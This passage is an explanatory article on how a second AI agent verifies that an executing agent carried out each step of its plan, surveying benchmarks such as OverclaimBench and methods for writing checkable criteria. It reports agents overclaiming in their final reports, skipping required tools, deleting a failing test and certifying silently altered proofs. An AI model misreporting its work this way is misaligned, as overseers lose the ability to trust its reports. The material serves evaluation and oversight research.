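# Verifying that an AI agent carried out each step of its plan, and how far the verifier can be trusted

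## Why an agent's own report does not show that its steps were carried out

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and reads the result. People give agents jobs that run for hours, usually with nobody watching. The agent writes a plan, works through it in a folder of files, and ends with a message about what it did. In step-by-step verification, a second AI agent receives that folder, often with a log of the first agent's actions, and judges whether the first agent did the work for each item of the plan.

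Suppose a charity gives an agent 60 supplier invoices and asks for a one-page summary of last year's spending. The agent plans five steps: read every invoice, enter each total in a spreadsheet, convert foreign amounts to euros at the rate on the invoice date, remove duplicates, and write the summary. It later reports that all five are done. A second agent then opens the spreadsheet, counts the rows, compares them with the invoices, and judges each step.

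The agent that handles the invoices is the *executing agent*, and the one that checks its work is the *verifier*. A *step* is one item of the plan, which the verifier judges separately. The folder is the *working directory*. The *final state* is everything as the executing agent left it, which here means files and in other jobs includes databases and online services. The *trace* is the record, in order, of the executing agent's actions and their results, such as the command that opened invoice 17 and the text it returned. A *snapshot* is a copy of the working directory as it was at a known moment. One taken before the work began lets the verifier see what changed.

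Each step also needs a *criterion*, a checkable condition that counts as proof that the agent carried it out. For the data-entry step, the criterion might be that the spreadsheet has one row for every invoice number in the folder. The verifier's *verdict* on a step is executed, not executed or undetermined. The third verdict is needed because reading a file leaves no mark on it, so a verifier that checks only the final state may be unable to tell whether the agent opened invoice 17.

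A *reference label* is the judgement, usually a human's, against which an evaluator scores the verifier's verdict. A *planted failure* is a fault that the evaluator deliberately inserts into a run, for example by deleting ten rows of the spreadsheet, to see whether the verifier finds it. *Plan adherence* is how closely the agent's actions match its planned steps, whatever the final result.

### Execution, correctness and task success

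Whether the agent carried out a step, whether it did so correctly, and whether the whole task succeeded are separate questions that people often confuse. The charity's agent might carry out the conversion step incorrectly by converting every foreign amount at today's exchange rate. It might do all five steps correctly and still produce a wrong total because the plan overlooked a second folder of refunds. Or it might leave twenty invoices unopened, copy their totals from an old ledger, and produce a page that is right to the cent, so that the task succeeds even though the agent never carried out the reading step.

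The same failures occur in real runs. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines customer-service runs that had earned a perfect score for their outcome. In eleven instances, the agent had skipped a calculator tool that its instructions required and had written the sum directly into its text. In one, it correctly gave $248 plus $259 as $507. A score based on the final database cannot detect the omission. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that 27–78% of the successes on a similar benchmark, depending on model and domain, involved some violation of procedure. The violations they counted include much more than skipped steps (misquoting company policy to a customer is one), and a language model judged them, so the range is best read as a sign that the problem is common.

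*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which an agent carried out real steps but did not deliver the result. The agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change waiting for approval. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request was not updated.

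Testing the outcome cannot show whether the agent followed its plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examines 21,120 runs of programming agents. It argues that, unless someone checks the trace against the plan, a task may have been solved through the agent's strategy or because the model had seen the benchmark's answers in training.

Agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan, then passed it to a generic agent loop that did not have to follow it. They counted a plan as kept only if every checkable step appeared in the trace in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between. Their headline result is that agents kept their plans in 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though the detailed results go as low as 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs.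 Agents kept longer plans less often. On a web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept 39% of its plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten.

An agent that learns something at step two may be right to drop step four, but its report is misleading if it still lists step four. There is some evidence that reports tend to do this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plan, action log and final report from thousands of real coding sessions, after reducing all three to sequences of six action types (reading, writing, executing and so on). The further the agent's actions departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan, although reports overall did not resemble the plan more than the log. Six action types are a coarse measure, but if the pattern holds, reports are least reliable when the agent has departed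 furthest from its plan, which is when a reader most needs to know which steps it skipped.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of agents' reports against their traces. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In each, an agent is asked to review a set of files and write a one-page brief that includes a note on how it scoped its review.

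| Scenario | What the agent must deliver | Files scored | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | A go or no-go on shipping a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Whether a set of mathematical proofs is ready for sign-off | 240 | 3 |
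| Sprint planning | A brief on a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

The material under review contains planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off or a backup job that reports success while failing. These defects test whether the executing agent finds them, unlike planted failures, which test a verifier.

Eight of the twelve agents ran in their makers' command-line tools: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, the luna, terra and sol versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four, the open-weight models GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent did each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs. Nothing blocked the work, since no tool was broken, no input was missing, and for the eight proprietary models, all of a scenario's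 files fit in the context window at once.

The coverage measure relies on lines of text that each occur in only one file of a scenario. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in the results of the agent's tool calls; its name or path alone is not enough. Reads by subagents, the helper agents that some of these systems start for parts of a job, count the same as reads by the main agent. The rule is about as generous as it could be, because a single line is enough to count the whole file.

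Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A language model sorted these incomplete runs by comparing what the agent delivered with the list of touched and untouched files. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of them, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These groups make up 80.4% of incomplete runs and roughly 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

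Some of the claims are blatantly false. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files and reported reading all 240 in full. Other claims would mislead even a careful reader. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its text.

An agent overclaims if its final response asserts work that its own trace contradicts. Both the response and the trace are on record, so applying this label doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. Studies of AI deception, by contrast, usually have to argue that a model knew the truth and meant to hide it, which is hard to show. Sonnet 5's sentence about 240 files is false given the trace, whether the cause was strategy, carelessness or a habit of phrasing. The quality of the brief doesn't affect the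 label either. An agent that skipped half the files and still found every defect has overclaimed if it says it read them all. But the rates don't show why agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suspect training that rewards the appearance of completion, though they say they did not test this.

The language model that sorted the reports is the least certain part of the measurement. The researchers had it judge each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight answers agreed for 91.1% of the runs. This suggests that the model was consistent, but not that it was correct. The coverage rule favours the agents because it counts a run as complete if the agent touched every file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and the rule counted its run as complete.

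Agents that skipped files missed more defects. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim does not itself cause the misses. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. The false claim does, however, remove the reader's reason to check the work again.

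In the remaining 16.8% of cases, the agent did the work but did it badly. When a model was given a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, in some runs it corrected the bad step while restating it, didn't mention the change, and certified the proof. A verifier that checked only whether the agent had opened the file would have correctly reported that it had.

Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs on six of the models, half with subagents required and half with them forbidden. Requiring subagents raised average file coverage from 86.9% to 97.3% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so agents that had not read every file rarely said so.

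The paper acknowledges that it used only five scenarios, and that developing them mostly by trying them out on Claude Opus may have biased the results against that model. It deliberately used large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and it warns against applying the rates to agentic work in general. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual, in which case the true rates would be higher.

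### How often it happens elsewhere

Other counts differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. They counted any wrong claim, including a miscounted to-do list. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, drew partly on the same collection but counted only severe cases, and found misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert.

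The behaviour can almost disappear on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each contain a tempting shortcut. Most of the fourteen agent configurations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. This is consistent with OverclaimBench, which used long, dull reading material and where simpler collections had failed to elicit overclaiming. Evaluators using ten-minute tasks should expect a rate of false reports far below the 80.4% figure.

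A report can be entirely true and still omit too much for a verifier to check the agent's steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports referred to about one action in eleven, though summaries are partly meant to leave things out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what reports leave out by asking a language model 4,799 questions about the state of the work. The model scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the agent's reports. For 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests, the gap was still 34.8 points at the end of the job.

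### Why a second agent does the checking, and its two errors

A person could check the agent's report by reading the trace and opening the files. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objections that human judgement is slow and expensive and that human judges disagree with one another. Fixed scripts are cheap and repeatable, but somebody must define in advance exactly what they check. A script can confirm that the charity's spreadsheet has 60 rows, but it can't easily determine whether the summary page covers every kind of spending. An agent may also write a different plan on each run, so somebody would have to keep writing new scripts. A language model that reads only a prepared bundle of text can interpret the wording, but it cannot open a file that the bundle leaves out. An agent acting as the judge can open that file, which is the idea behind what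 the survey calls Agent-as-a-Judge.

Outside checks do help. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake, and on average they completed 51% of the chained requests. Allowing one round of repair after an external check flagged a failure raised this to 59%. But an agent may not be reliable enough to supply that check, since the agents in the same experiments were right 53% of the time when asked whether a piece of code was correct. Judging whether code is correct is harder than judging whether a step was carried out, and a verifier with a clear criterion should do better than chance, but this is not guaranteed.

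A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false accept* is marking a step as executed when the agent did not carry it out, and a *false reject* is marking a step as not executed when the agent did carry it out.

| | The agent carried out the step | The agent did not carry out the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: executed** | Correct | False accept |
| **Verdict: not executed** | False reject | Correct |

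The table does not include verdicts of "undetermined", which an evaluator has to count separately. The two errors also do different harm. After a false accept, the charity files its summary with invoices missing and nobody looks again. Someone can correct a false reject by spending ten minutes confirming that the work was fine, but if nobody does, the agent gets a worse record than it deserves.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested how well a language model could check claims in agents' reports, rather than planned steps. The model decided whether the action log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify, and the researchers then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported and rejected 7 of the 36 they found supported. These counts do not give its error rate on ordinary reports, because these were the harder claims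 and the sample was chosen to span the model's different verdicts. Still, the model made so many errors that the researchers drew no conclusion from the rate of false claims calculated from its verdicts.

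## Turning a plan into steps that can be checked

Before a verifier can judge an agent's work, somebody has to turn the plan into a list of steps and write a criterion for each one. The wording matters because people interpret the same plan differently. Oota and colleagues had two people read 100 traces from simulated household tasks and decide whether the agent had kept to its plan. The two readers disagreed on 29 traces.

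### Splitting the plan

A trace can contain several plans or none. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Goal-Plan-Action framework, a set of language-model judges that each rate one aspect of a trace. The instructions for rating plans include a workable way to find them. The first section labelled as a plan counts as the initial plan, and later ones count as revisions. If no section has that label, the judge looks for a plan in the agent's written reasoning, and if there is none there either, it reports that there is no plan. It must not use the agent's later actions to fill gaps in the plan. The researchers did not score plan adherence for a coding agent that did not write out its plans.

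A step should be something that the agent could do or skip independently of the other steps. "Enter each total and convert the foreign amounts" is two steps, because the agent might enter the totals without converting the foreign amounts. Splitting too finely makes the score misleading. If the charity's evaluator treats each of the 60 invoices as a separate reading step, 60 of the 64 verdicts are about reading, and an agent that never wrote the summary still scores 98%. It is better to keep "read every invoice" as one step and have the verifier also report how many invoices it found evidence for.

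Some steps are too vague to check, such as "make sure the data looks right". The evaluator can rewrite this as "compare the spreadsheet's sum with the invoices", but the agent never planned that comparison, so a verdict of "not executed" would partly reflect the evaluator's guess. The evaluator can avoid guessing by asking the agent to restate the step before it starts work, or can leave the step out. Oota and colleagues removed text that described no action and did not score steps that they could not match to any kind of action. Leaving steps out is reasonable, but it favours agents that write vague plans, since they have fewer steps to fail. An evaluator who compares agents should report how many steps of each agent's plans went unscored.

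### Two ways a criterion can be wrong

If a criterion is badly written, an agent can meet it without doing the step, or do the step without meeting it. Most first drafts have both faults, as these examples for the charity's plan show.

| Step | First draft of the criterion | Satisfied without the step | Not satisfied despite the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter each total | The spreadsheet has 60 rows | The agent listed the invoice numbers and left the totals blank | The agent put foreign invoices on a second sheet |
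| Convert foreign amounts | There is a column headed "EUR" | The column repeats the original amounts | The agent overwrote the original amounts with euro values |
| Remove duplicates | The spreadsheet has fewer rows than before | The agent deleted a valid row | The agent looked and found no duplicates |
| Write the summary | A file called summary.pdf exists | The file is last year's summary | The agent saved the summary under another name |

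In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model, the critic, to look for such cases before any checking starts. They apply the test to claims about an agent's work in general, and it also applies directly to planned steps. Let *c* be the statement that the agent carried out the step, φ₁, …, φₙ the conditions that make up the criterion, and *s* any situation the agent could have left behind.

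- The criterion is insufficient if there is an *s* that satisfies all of φ₁, …, φₙ although *c* is false.
- The criterion is over-strict if there is an *s* in which *c* is true but at least one of φ₁, …, φₙ fails.

The critic only has to describe, without running anything, one situation in which the criterion would give the wrong result. The writer then revises the criterion. For example, suppose the draft criterion for the data-entry step is "the spreadsheet has 60 rows". The critic points out that the totals could be blank, so the writer requires an amount in every row. The critic then points out that some invoices could be on a second sheet, so the writer changes the criterion to "each of the 60 invoice numbers appears beside an amount, on any sheet". Next the critic objects that the agent might have copied the amounts from an old ledger. The writer can overrule this objection because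 the agent would still have entered the totals, and reading the invoices is a separate step with its own criterion.

A critic can always invent a more far-fetched situation, such as a forged invoice, so the exchange needs a limit. Sun and colleagues allow a fixed number of rounds, and if an objection still stands after the last one, the claim stays unverified. For a planned step, the equivalent verdict is "undetermined". The test guarantees nothing, because a critic may not think of the situation that occurs, but it takes little effort compared with rerunning an evaluation.

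The critic's objections often concern the difference between doing a step and doing it correctly. Suppose the criterion for the conversion step requires the exchange rate on the invoice date. An agent that used today's rate then gets a verdict of "not executed", although it did convert the amounts. If the criterion requires only euro amounts, the verdict is "executed" and doesn't show the mistake. Checking the conversion and the rate separately records both facts.

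An evaluator must also decide whether the agent has to use the method it planned. In the Goal-Plan-Action framework, the judge of plan adherence checks that the trace "strictly corresponds to each planned (or replanned) step", regardless of the plan's quality. Under a literal reading, an agent that planned to use a spreadsheet program but ran a script instead has departed from its plan, even if the resulting table is identical. A criterion that checks only the result would accept either method.

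A check on whether the agent did the work should usually accept any method, because agents often learn along the way that a planned tool is unsuitable. The exception is a step meant to ensure that the agent uses a particular method. The customer-service agents that added up prices in their text got the sum right but broke an instruction to use the calculator, and a criterion that accepted any method would have passed them.

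Jia and colleagues tested their strict judge on 59 traces of a research agent in which human annotators had marked errors. It caught 89% of the 65 plan-adherence errors, but its precision was 52%, so about half of what it flagged did not match an adherence error in the human labels. The researchers attribute this partly to incomplete labels and the small number of such errors. When they grouped overall scores into three bands, the judge and a human agreed on 86% of the traces. The judge appears better at ranking traces by adherence than at identifying which step an agent failed to follow.

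### Who should write the criteria, and when

The executing agent has the most information about what each step was meant to do, but if it also writes the acceptance criteria, it can choose ones that its work is bound to satisfy. Sun and colleagues avoid this by having a model write the criteria using only the task and a description of the starting files. Because that model receives neither the trace nor the result, the agent cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".

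*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a strong language model plans a task and other models carry it out. The planner divides the task into steps and records which steps need the output of which others. For every step, it also writes a set of checks called verification functions. Some are short Python programs that test, for instance, whether an output exists, has the right format and gives the right value. Others are instructions to a language model, such as to make sure that a summary mentions certain terms. The planner's instructions ask for one assertion per check and for steps that can be verified.

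A smaller model then carries out each step without seeing the overall task, and a verifier runs the checks. If any check fails, the step fails. By default, the model gets up to three attempts at a step. If they all fail, the planner receives the record of the failure and writes a new plan.

One of the paper's examples is a competition problem that asks for a value of *x* that does not solve the equation (1+a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a+2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of *a*. The model solved for *a*, saw that the denominator was zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and gave both as answers. But at *x* = −2 every term cancels, so −2 solves the equation for every *a*. A general-purpose verifier, given only the step's instruction, accepted the answer. A Python check written by VeriMAP's planner caught the mistake by examining which symbols remained in the expression.

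That general-purpose verifier belonged to a comparison system that used each step's instruction as the criterion for that step, so the comparison shows roughly the effect of writing explicit criteria. The table gives the percentage of all tasks in which the verifier passed a wrong output and the percentage in which it failed a correct one.

| Task set | Wrong but passed: written checks | Wrong but passed: instruction only | Correct but failed: written checks | Correct but failed: instruction only |
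|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (MultiHopRAG) | 21.2 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 2.1 | 13.5 | 18.6 | 0.7 |
| Hard programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 23.0 | 71.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.4 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Competition mathematics (Olympiads) | 55.4 | 65.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

On the hard programs, 28.4% of the comparison system's solutions were correct and the other 71.6% were wrong but passed, so the verifier that had only the instruction rejected nothing. Written checks caught many of the wrong programs but also failed correct ones. On the short programs, failing correct ones was by far the more common error. Over-strict checks like these can make an agent look much worse than it is. Written checks let more wrong answers through only on the news questions, where most checks were in ordinary language.

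These figures are about whether an output was correct, which is harder to judge than whether the agent carried out a step. They also come from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models, so the difference between the two kinds of criterion is more informative than the rates themselves. VeriMAP's replanning is unsuitable for an evaluation because, after repeated failures, the planner rewrites the checks along with the plan, with information about what failed, and nothing stops it from making the checks easier.

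An evaluator who has already seen the finished spreadsheet may also be tempted to write criteria that describe it, including its gaps. If the sheet has 52 rows, "most invoices appear" may start to look like a sensible requirement. Oota and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues, take a similar precaution when they rate the quality of a plan, by forbidding the judge to use anything that happened afterwards.

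The evaluator can copy the plan out of the trace after the run, so the agent doesn't have to stop between planning and working. Whoever writes the criteria then gets the plan and a snapshot from before the work began. Because they haven't seen the results, they have to guess at file names and formats, which makes over-strict criteria more likely. A criterion should therefore describe what must be true and leave the verifier to find where. If a criterion is plainly wrong once the results are in, the evaluator should record the change and judge every affected run again, including those whose verdicts looked right.

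### Conditional, merged, reordered and revised steps

A conditional step, such as "if any invoice is in dollars, convert it", needs a check on the condition as well as on the action. The verifier should check the original invoices for any in dollars, since the agent may have overlooked them. If there were none, the evaluator should leave the step out of the count, because marking it as executed would credit the agent for doing nothing. Some steps are implicitly conditional. "Remove duplicates" requires no change to a spreadsheet that has no duplicates, so the final state is the same whether or not the agent searched for them.

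Plans can also list alternatives. In an example from Oota and colleagues, an agent in a simulated kitchen had to heat a tomato and throw it away. Its plan gave one path for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took a tomato from the countertop. A checker that requires every listed step would expect the agent to collect and heat a tomato twice. For such a plan, the checker should require the agent to complete only one path.

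Agents often merge steps. A single script might enter all 60 totals, convert the foreign ones and drop duplicates. A verifier that assigns each action to only one step would count the script as evidence of data entry and find no evidence for the other two steps. The verifier should judge each step by its own criterion and let one action count as evidence for several steps.

The order of steps should count only where it affects the work. The charity's agent has to read an invoice before entering its total, but it can remove duplicates before or after converting currencies. VeriMAP's plans include which steps depend on which others. If the plan is an ordinary numbered list, the evaluator has to mark the dependencies, preferably when writing the criteria.

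Steps are harder to check when the agent revises its plan. Oota and colleagues gave a language-model judge a rubric adapted from Jia and colleagues. If the agent explicitly revises its plan, the judge compares its actions with the revised plan. Extra actions and retries count against the agent only if they replace a planned step. The rubric also requires concrete evidence for each step, and the judge is not allowed to infer that a step happened because the task succeeded.

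A high completion rate is weak evidence that an agent carried out its original plan if the agent can edit that plan, because it can delete steps it has not done. Oota and colleagues also built executors that each enforce a particular style of planning, including one that revises the remaining plan as it goes. On software repairs, the revising executor completed 100% of its planned steps in every run, while one that worked through a fixed hierarchy of sub-goals completed its full plan in at most 0.5% of runs. With the model DeepSeek-V4, however, the hierarchical executor repaired more of the bugs, 44% against 40%.

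A sensible rule is to accept a revision to the plan only if the trace records it, with a reason, before the agent finishes, and to count dropped steps separately. The evaluator should also keep the original plan to check whether the final report still lists steps that the agent dropped.

### Scoring a whole plan

*From Plan to Action*, by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, combines verdicts on single steps into a score for each of its 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software bugs. The agent's plan came from its instructions, which were to find the relevant code (navigation, N), write a test that shows the bug (reproduction, R), edit the code (patch, P) and test the repair (validation, V).

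A program assigns each action to one of these phases. Opening a file is navigation and editing the application is a patch. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests belongs to none of the four. If Φ is the set of planned phases, *S* the set of phases that occur in the run and *m* the number of planned phases, the scores are:

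- Phase coverage: PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m. Here iₖ is the position at which the *k*-th planned phase first occurs, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the longest run of increasing numbers that remains after deleting any others.
- Fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|, which falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan.
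- Overall compliance: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3), the geometric mean of the three.

In one of their examples, the agent wrote a test before it had looked at the code. The plan's phases are navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, in that order, and they first occur at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. Removing the 5 leaves an increasing sequence of length 3, so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1 because all four phases occur. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is also 1 and overall compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

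In another example, the agent went straight from navigation to patching and then submitted its work. Coverage is 2/4. The order score is also 2/4, even though the two phases came in the right order, because the formula still divides by four. A skipped phase therefore lowers the overall score twice. If fidelity is 1, the overall score here is about 0.63. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, a high score on one measure can't fully make up for a low score on another.

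One action is enough for a phase to count in the scores, so a trivial test that the agent ran once earns full credit for validation. Two of the four models also lost fidelity points for often running the project's existing tests, which the researchers consider useful. The scores therefore describe the overall pattern of a run and can't replace a criterion for each step.

Compliance varied a good deal between models. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added work of its own. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but left out or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the other two models showed no reliable difference.

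The researchers also varied the plan. Every model repaired fewer bugs without a plan, and an incomplete plan tended to be worse than no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps helped. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands in hundreds of runs once the plan changed, which makes some of these results less informative. On 31 problems from a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average.

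Even without a plan, the agents followed much of the standard workflow, presumably out of habit from training. A high compliance score therefore shows that the agent went through the phases, but not that it did so because of its instructions. The researchers recommend treating compliance as a signal and warn against maximising it, since agents sometimes do better by adapting the plan.

All of this depends on assigning actions to the right phases. To check the program that did so, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions without seeing its answers. Agreement among the two people and the program was 0.99 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the sample was an easy one, made up of the first action the program had assigned to each of the four phases in 80 runs, so it could not reveal actions the program had wrongly left out of every phase. The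 check does support the order scores, which use these same first actions.

Oota and colleagues score plans that agents write themselves. Their rule is stricter because every checkable step has to appear in the declared order, and a run fails if even one step is missing. A program matches each step to the agent's actions by purpose and target, so "put mug in coffeemachine" matches a command to move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model kept to its plan, overall and by the number of steps.

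| Benchmark | Model | Overall | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | DeepSeek-V4 | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | DeepSeek-V4 | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
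| SWE-bench (software repairs) | DeepSeek-V4 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

Some of the zeros for long plans are based on very few runs. The paper's text gives 66–69% for WebArena, but its table gives 42–68%.

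The all-or-nothing rule accounts for part of these low figures. An agent with a constant 90% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, keeps 59% of its five-step plans and 35% of its ten-step plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4's rate of 39% for plans of four or five steps corresponds to about 81% per step. At that rate it would keep about 10% of eleven-step plans, not far from the 6% in the table. On ALFWorld, however, the decline is much steeper. Gemma-4-26B kept 50% of its plans of four or five steps, which would imply about 36% for six or seven, but it kept only 5% of those. Long plans may really be harder to keep there, or the agents may have run out of actions, since each run was limited to 24.

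The rule also doesn't allow for revisions. DeepSeek-V4 declared most of its ALFWorld plans as sequential, which the researchers define as plans the agent updates as it learns more. Yet the program compares the agent's actions with the original list, and by that measure the model followed about 30% of these plans. An unknown number of the rest may have been sensibly revised. Plans with alternative paths almost always fail the check, but there are too few of them to change the results much. Excluding them would raise Gemma-4-26B's rate on Mind2Web only from 28% to about 30%.

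The comparison with human readers leaves open how much too strict the rule is. Kappa was 0.35 between the two people who read the 100 household traces, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each of them. The researchers take this as a sign that the program has no systematic bias. But agreement was low in every pairing, and kappa does not show whether the program marked more runs as failures than the readers did. Judging the same traces again under a looser rule that accepts recorded revisions and harmless changes of order would show how much of the gap remains. Until then, the table is best read as the share of runs in which an agent did everything it had listed, in the order listed. The share of individual steps that agents skipped could be far smaller than the failure rates suggest.

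## Choosing what evidence the verifier may see

Even a well-written criterion is useless if the verifier has no evidence that bears on it. An evaluator has to decide before the run what to record, because some of the evidence will be gone by the time the agent finishes.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do office and technical work, define verification as a judgement based on the task, the starting state, the trace, the current state and the outcome. In practice, an evaluator can choose from five sources:

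- The final state.
- A before-and-after comparison, which lists the differences between a snapshot from before the run and the final state.
- A snapshot after every step.
- The trace.
- The agent's own report.

| Kind of step | Final state | Before-and-after comparison | Snapshot after every step | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a file | Shows the file, but not whether it is new | Shows that the file is new | Also shows a file that the agent deleted in a later step | Shows the command, but not that the file was saved |
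| Change a value | Shows only the present value | Shows the net change | Also shows values that a later step overwrote | Shows the attempt, but not that the new value was saved |
| Read a document | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Shows the text that the agent received |
| Run a test | Nothing, unless the test saves a log | Shows whether the log is new | Also shows at which step the log appeared | Shows the command and the test's output |
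| Delete a temporary file | Shows that no such file remains | Misses a file made and deleted during the run | Shows the file appear and disappear, if it outlasted a step | Shows the command, but not that the file is gone |
| Contact a service | Nothing, unless the verifier can see the service's records | Shows a new entry, if the snapshots include those records | Also shows when the entry appeared | Shows the request and the reply, but not what the service did next |
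| Refrain from an action | Shows only that no forbidden result remains | Rules out lasting changes | Rules out changes that outlasted a step | Rules out the action only if the trace is complete |

The table has no column for the agent's report because the report isn't enough to verify any of these steps, though it can help the verifier find a file with an unexpected name. The last row is the hardest to verify. If the charity's agent must not alter the original invoices, comparing the files before and after shows whether it did. If it must not email any suppliers, the folder can't show whether it did, and the trace is enough only if it covers everything the agent could have done. An agent can write a script that sends email, and many traces record that the script ran but not what it did.

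### What the final state leaves out

Some steps leave no file, and others leave results that later steps overwrite. Suppose the charity's agent enters each total in its original currency and then replaces the foreign amounts with euros. The finished spreadsheet has only the euro amounts, so the verifier can't check whether the agent first copied the foreign totals correctly. A snapshot taken between the two steps would contain the foreign totals, but snapshots taken before and after the whole task would not.

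In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), 411 of 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant work concern what the agent did on the way to its result, such as which account it consulted. Many of these actions leave nothing in the final state. The paper's verifier, SAURON, reads both the state and the trace, and it did better on these criteria than verifiers without the trace.

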